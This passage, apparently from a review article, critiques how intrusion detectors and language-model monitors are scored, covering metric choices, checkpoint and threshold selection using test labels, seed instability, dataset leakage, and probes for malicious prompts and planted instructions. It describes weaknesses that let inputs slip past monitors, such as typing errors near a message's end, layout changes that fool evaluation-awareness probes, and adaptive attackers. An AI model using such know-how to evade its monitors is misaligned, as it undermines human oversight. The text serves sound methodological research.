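The rule in the last column counts a labelled node as found if an alarm went off within two steps of it, and it ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled node. One alarm can therefore count as finding hundreds of nodes, which is how 994 alarms produced 12,847 successes. This means the published precision is not the share of alarms that were correct. An analyst who read all 994 alarms would have found seven nodes from ThreaTrace's own list.

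Published precisions are not comparable unless they use the same list of attack nodes and the same rule for counting matches. Switching to the shorter list slightly raises ThreaTrace's precision if only exact matches count, but cuts it to a twenty-fifth of its value if neighbours also earn credit. Changing the list alone can also change precision drastically. Magic's alarms have a precision of 0.944 with ThreaTrace's labels and less than 0.001 with Orthrus's.

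Closeness to an attack is not enough to show that an alarm helps an analyst. Moon and colleagues found that false alarms from the corrected version of Velox were often close to attack nodes, but so were harmless nodes of the same type with as many connections. This weakens the argument for the generous rule that an alarm next to an attack may still lead an analyst to it. Exact matching is also imperfect, because nobody has established which of the two lists is right.

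### What attack detection precision measures

Precision and recall count nodes, but an operator may care more about whether the detector notices each attack at all. Attack detection precision (ADP), by which Bilot and colleagues compared Velox and Orthrus, serves this purpose. To compute it, researchers lower the threshold step by step and record, for each level of precision, the largest share of attacks with at least one flagged node. ADP is the area under that curve:

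ADP = ∫₀¹ C(p) dp

where *C(p)* is the share of attacks found at precision *p*. Suppose a recording contains three attacks. The two highest-scoring nodes belong to two of them, and the next node from any attack, which belongs to the third, is in 21st place. The detector finds two attacks at a precision of 1, and all three at a precision of 3/21, or 0.14. If we read the curve as a staircase, ADP is 0.14 · 1 + 0.86 · ⅔, or about 0.71.

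If the third attack had ranked 3,000th, ADP would be 0.667, the same to three decimals as if the detector had never found it. A detector can thus have a respectable ADP even if it ranks an attack so low that no analyst would reach it. In one of Moon and colleagues' training runs, Orthrus had an ADP of 0.50, but an analyst would have had to read 6,754 nodes to reach the last attack.

An analyst with limited time might also prefer the detector with the lower ADP. On the CLEARSCOPE recording, Kairos had a slightly higher average ADP than Orthrus (0.154 against 0.120), although the ranges overlapped. But Orthrus placed a node from every attack among its top 100 in all ten of its runs, while Kairos did so in four of its five.

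Ties are a further problem because when many nodes share a score, their order is arbitrary. In one configuration, reordering the tied nodes alone raised the average number of nodes an analyst would have to read from 24 to more than 46,000.

All these figures come from ranking a completed recording, but an analyst has to act as alerts arrive. Moon and colleagues replayed another recording with a cap of ten alerts. The cap discarded both alerts that pointed to the attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue.

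A detector can also get a full ADP score by finding just one node per attack. Guerra and colleagues report average precision as well, because a detector may catch an attack but flag too few of the attack's processes to support an investigation.

### Choosing a version with the test answers

Developers save copies of a neural network, called checkpoints, as it changes during training, and must choose one to report. If they choose the one that does best on the test, its score partly reflects luck. For example, if seven checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random noise, the best score will on average be about 1.35 standard deviations above their true level.

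Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine detectors and found that four of them (Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and Magic) used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a combination of models. Magic's training data also included events from after the test period. They found no such use of test labels in four others, and no documentation of where the thresholds came from in the ninth, Kairos.

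To measure the effect, they trained Orthrus and the corrected Velox 40 times each on two recordings and saved seven checkpoints per run. They then compared the checkpoint with the best test score to the last checkpoint, which can be chosen without knowing the answers.

| Recording and detector | ADP, best checkpoint on the test | ADP, last checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
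| CADETS, Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Most of the advantage came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to do well in a particular run, which an operator can't do in advance. Moon and colleagues tested whether the detectors were instead generally better earlier in training, which would justify choosing an earlier checkpoint. They chose each run's checkpoint by the average results of the other 39 runs, and this changed the average ADP by at most 0.04 compared with the last checkpoint.

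The same detector still did better on each recording, so the fault inflated the scores more than it distorted the comparison. The inflation was also smaller elsewhere, with a median drop in score of only 0.03 across 30 configurations.

Using labelled attacks to choose a checkpoint is legitimate if those attacks come from outside the test data. Guerra and colleagues chose their checkpoint using attacks from an earlier period and used the test period only for the final scores.

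### Untuned baselines and unstable runs

A new detector looks better if its developers tune it carefully but run older detectors with their default settings. Bilot and Pasquier list this among nine common shortcomings but give no figure for its effect. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be. They tried several reasonable rules for deciding whether two log entries concern the same process or connection, a detail that few papers discuss. On the same data, Magic's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 depending on the rule, while the scores of NodLink and Orthrus changed by less than 0.10. A developer who optimised the rule for only one detector could give it a large lead without improving the method.

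Many detectors are also unstable. The same detector can work well when trained with one random starting value (seed) and fail when trained with another. In Moon and colleagues' tests on CADETS, five runs of NodLink had ADPs from 0.00 to 0.67, with an average of 0.32, and Flash's ADPs ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. A paper that reported only NodLink's best run would have given a score about twice the average, and an operator who trained it once could have got a detector that missed everything.

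### What the DARPA recordings leave out

Most of these scores come from DARPA's recordings, in which the background activity is partly synthetic and the attacks are conspicuous. Scripts that repeat the same tasks produce little unusual activity, so an anomaly detector raises fewer false alarms than it would among real employees.

Xiao and colleagues compared the DARPA recordings with activity on a real computer by measuring how much of each process's activity was new relative to earlier logs. In the DARPA recordings, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% new activity. On the real computer, only about 65% did, and roughly one process in five had entirely new activity.

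The recordings also contain errors. In one part of CADETS, the recording process produced faulty data, so Guerra and colleagues excluded the affected nodes from the scores. In THEIA, the settings of the program that generated the background activity changed partway through, so the researchers used only the last, stable part of the recording. A detector tested on the whole recording could have flagged the change in settings as an attack.

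### Two attacks on real companies

Xiao and colleagues also ran their five detectors on two real attacks. They had first reproduced each detector's published results, so faulty installation is unlikely to explain the results on these attacks.

The larger attack compromised more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The intruders got into databases with weak passwords, disguised their program as part of the database software, and scheduled it to run regularly. The researchers trained the detectors on four days of logs from one affected server and tested them on the first day of the attack. The other attack was the long-running information theft that began before anyone installed a detector.

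| Detector | AUROC, mining | Malicious nodes caught, mining | Harmless nodes flagged, mining | AUROC, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.39 | 39% | 51% | 0.42 |
| Flash | 0.54 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.49 |
| Orthrus | 0.64 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0.54 |
| Kairos | 0.56 | 2% | 52% | 0.48 |
| NodLink | 0.92 | 86% | 19% | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.611 | | | 0.574 |

Without NodLink, the averages would be 0.53 and 0.48, about the same as guessing. NodLink did well on the mining attack because it relies on the text of commands. The attackers had encoded their commands to hide them, and encoded commands were rare on that server.

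These two attacks came from a single organisation that cannot share its data, so other researchers can't check the figures. Xiao and colleagues found the attacks by reading alerts from a detector built on expert rules. The rules had therefore flagged something in attacks that four of the five learned detectors barely distinguished from normal activity. But choosing attacks this way favours rules, because an attack that no rule flagged could not have been chosen.

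Even NodLink, the successful detector, would have been hard to use because it flagged almost 40,000 harmless nodes on one server in one day. Many of these were repeated runs of the same program. Grouping repeated runs would leave 433 items to check, 112 of them malicious.

This fits the reasons practitioners give for not adopting these detectors. *Are We There Yet?* (2023), an industrial study cited by Moon and colleagues, identified the effort of sorting through and interpreting alarms as an obstacle to adoption. Jiang and colleagues likewise blame large volumes of output unrelated to the attack. Companies that declined to buy a detector with near-perfect published accuracy were not necessarily being too cautious, because the scores did not measure the work they would have had to do.

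### Testing probes on datasets they have not seen

Researchers who build probes usually combine several public datasets, set aside a random part of each as a test, and train on the rest. The test examples are new, but they come from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with a harder test, using 18 datasets with a total of about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. He trained a linear probe on 17 of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

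| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The lower figures may still be slightly too high, because he chose the layer for each model by its results on the omitted datasets.

Test scores overstate performance partly because of how people build the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that learns to recognise a company's old emails, for example, can label all of them harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from using only the activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

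Dataset recognition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUROC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Fomin does not claim to have found the cause.

The averages also mask failures that nobody could have predicted from an ordinary test. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of attacks, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

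In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design.

They also tried a much smaller change, adding about three ordinary typing errors to each message. For a probe that read only the last token of the message, the AUROC barely moved, from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typing error strongly changes the activations where it occurs, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens, so errors near the end of the message affect this probe most. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the loss in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Developers can easily fix such a weakness once they know about it, but they would not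 have found it from the AUROC alone.

A probe can also respond to a prompt's layout rather than its meaning. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. When prompts from real use were laid out like benchmark questions, the probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on pairs that separated layout from context learned the intended distinction.

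Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a demanding test, and it may understate performance for an operator whose traffic resembles the training data. Probes also remained useful under this test. Fomin's probe caught 53% of instructions planted in outside material while flagging 3.7% of harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard caught 27% while flagging 3.0%. On plainly harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to recognise, it caught 97% and the probe caught 65%.

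Comparisons between probes and text monitors can also mislead when the text monitor's prompt hasn't been tuned. Fomin asked Llama to judge prompts using four differently worded instructions. Depending on the wording, Llama caught between 11% and 93% of planted instructions and flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. A researcher who tried only one wording could make a probe look far better or far worse than a text monitor. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this by trying eight other prompts for their Gemini monitors, none of which improved the results significantly.

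### When language models write the examples and the labels

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that the training data for activation probes is almost always synthetic. Developers use it because they can't wait for thousands of real attacks. Synthetic data can still be good if it is varied. The paper cites earlier work in which truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, but kept improving as researchers added datasets.

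When the same language model writes both the training and the test conversations, a probe can score well by recognising that model's usual style and plots. GAVEL had low false-positive rates on a test of this kind, but the rate was several times higher on one public collection of conversations.

Scores like the Iris probe's, which measure agreement with a language model's labels, can also mislead. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and the labelling model finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the harmless sessions. It labels 199 sessions harmful, 99 of them wrongly. A perfect probe would appear to catch only about half of the harmful sessions, while a probe that made the same mistakes as the labelling model would appear to catch them all. When harm is rare, even a small error rate in the labels can therefore make the worse probe score higher.

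Kramár and colleagues relied less on such labels than most. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled their short attack prompts, but their multi-turn conversations were synthetic, and a language model checked whether the attacks disguised as stories still produced harmful answers. The researchers suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors they measured.

### Thresholds, seeds and headline figures

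Recent work on probes already avoids some of the faults of the host detectors. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between training, validation and test, and each of their test sets differed in kind from the data used for training and for setting thresholds. For example, the harmless everyday prompts in the test set were all about programming, and none of those in the validation set were. They chose each probe's threshold using only the validation data. Reflection AI did the same for the Iris probe. Because Gao fixed his threshold before testing, the test revealed that his probe caught no unsafe acts.

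They also trained each probe design with 100 seeds and used the validation data to choose one. This lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed. The choice of design mattered far more. With typical seeds, the error was 6.4% for a simple linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. Probes trained this way seem much more stable than NodLink or Flash, although a few designs varied widely. Often, another seed would have done much better on the test than the chosen one. If the researchers had picked seeds by test results, they would have published better scores for probes that were no better in use.

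Some other probe results depend on choices made using test data. Dong and colleagues chose a layer this way and Cunningham and colleagues chose weights, both milder versions of the checkpoint fault. Kramár and colleagues took the best operating point for their cascade from the test results, which they consider unproblematic because they varied only one parameter.

A carefully measured test error can still mislead readers who don't know what it combines. Kramár and colleagues' probe with windowed attention has a test error of only 2.64%, but it missed many of the attacks that unfolded over several turns or were disguised as stories. The error can be low despite these misses because it is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a service with very few attackers. An operator who mainly fears one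 catastrophic attack would need different weights or the separate figures, which the researchers also publish.

### Replayed attacks and rare incidents

In many tests, including Reflection AI's replay of its red team's attacks on Beam and Kramár and colleagues' test with a list of known jailbreaks, the attackers never responded to the monitor. Replays are useful for comparing monitors on identical attacks, but the live attempts against Anthropic's complete system are better evidence of how a monitor performs once people know it is there. Both host detectors and model monitors perform worse against attackers who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

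The best test would use real incidents, but there are few of them, and companies seldom share the records. Small numbers support only weak conclusions. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent incidents, the lowest recall *r* that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

rⁿ = 0.05

A monitor that has caught two incidents out of two could still have a true recall as low as 22%. After ten out of ten, its recall could be as low as 74%, and it would have to catch 59 out of 59 to rule out anything below 95%. These figures assume that the incidents are independent. The attack on Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, but they came from related agents on the same kind of task, so flagging all of them would be closer to passing one test than 1,300.

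Test sets of real incidents are also biased, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. A new monitor may do well on them and still miss kinds of harm that nobody has noticed yet.

### What a report on a monitor should state

Moon and colleagues turned their findings into six requirements for reports on host detectors, and most apply to model monitors with little change. The list below combines them with the tests that Fomin, Guerra and colleagues, and Bilot and Pasquier recommend. A report should state:

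- what the monitor scores (a token, a chunk, a session or a node), who or what labelled the test data, and whether an alarm counts as correct only if it hits a labelled item itself
- how the developers chose the threshold, checkpoint, layer and other settings, and that no test labels influenced the choice
- how many times they trained the monitor, with the average and the range of results as well as the best
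- whether the training data is older than the validation data, and the validation data older than the test data
- how many alarms the monitor raises in a day, and how many someone must read to find every attack
- how it performs on each dataset whose source was absent from training
- how it compares with a simple alternative that received the same tuning
- where others can find the score of each test item, so that they can recount the results

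Few studies will meet every point. Moon and colleagues' study fully meets three of their own six requirements and partly meets the rest. One reason is that they inherited settings from earlier software and can't establish how its developers chose them.

Test scores also overstate how well model monitors perform in use. Monitors' scores fall when whole datasets are left out of training, much as host intrusion detectors' scores fell on real attacks. Probe developers have already adopted some of the remedies, but they still lack enough real incidents to check how well they work.
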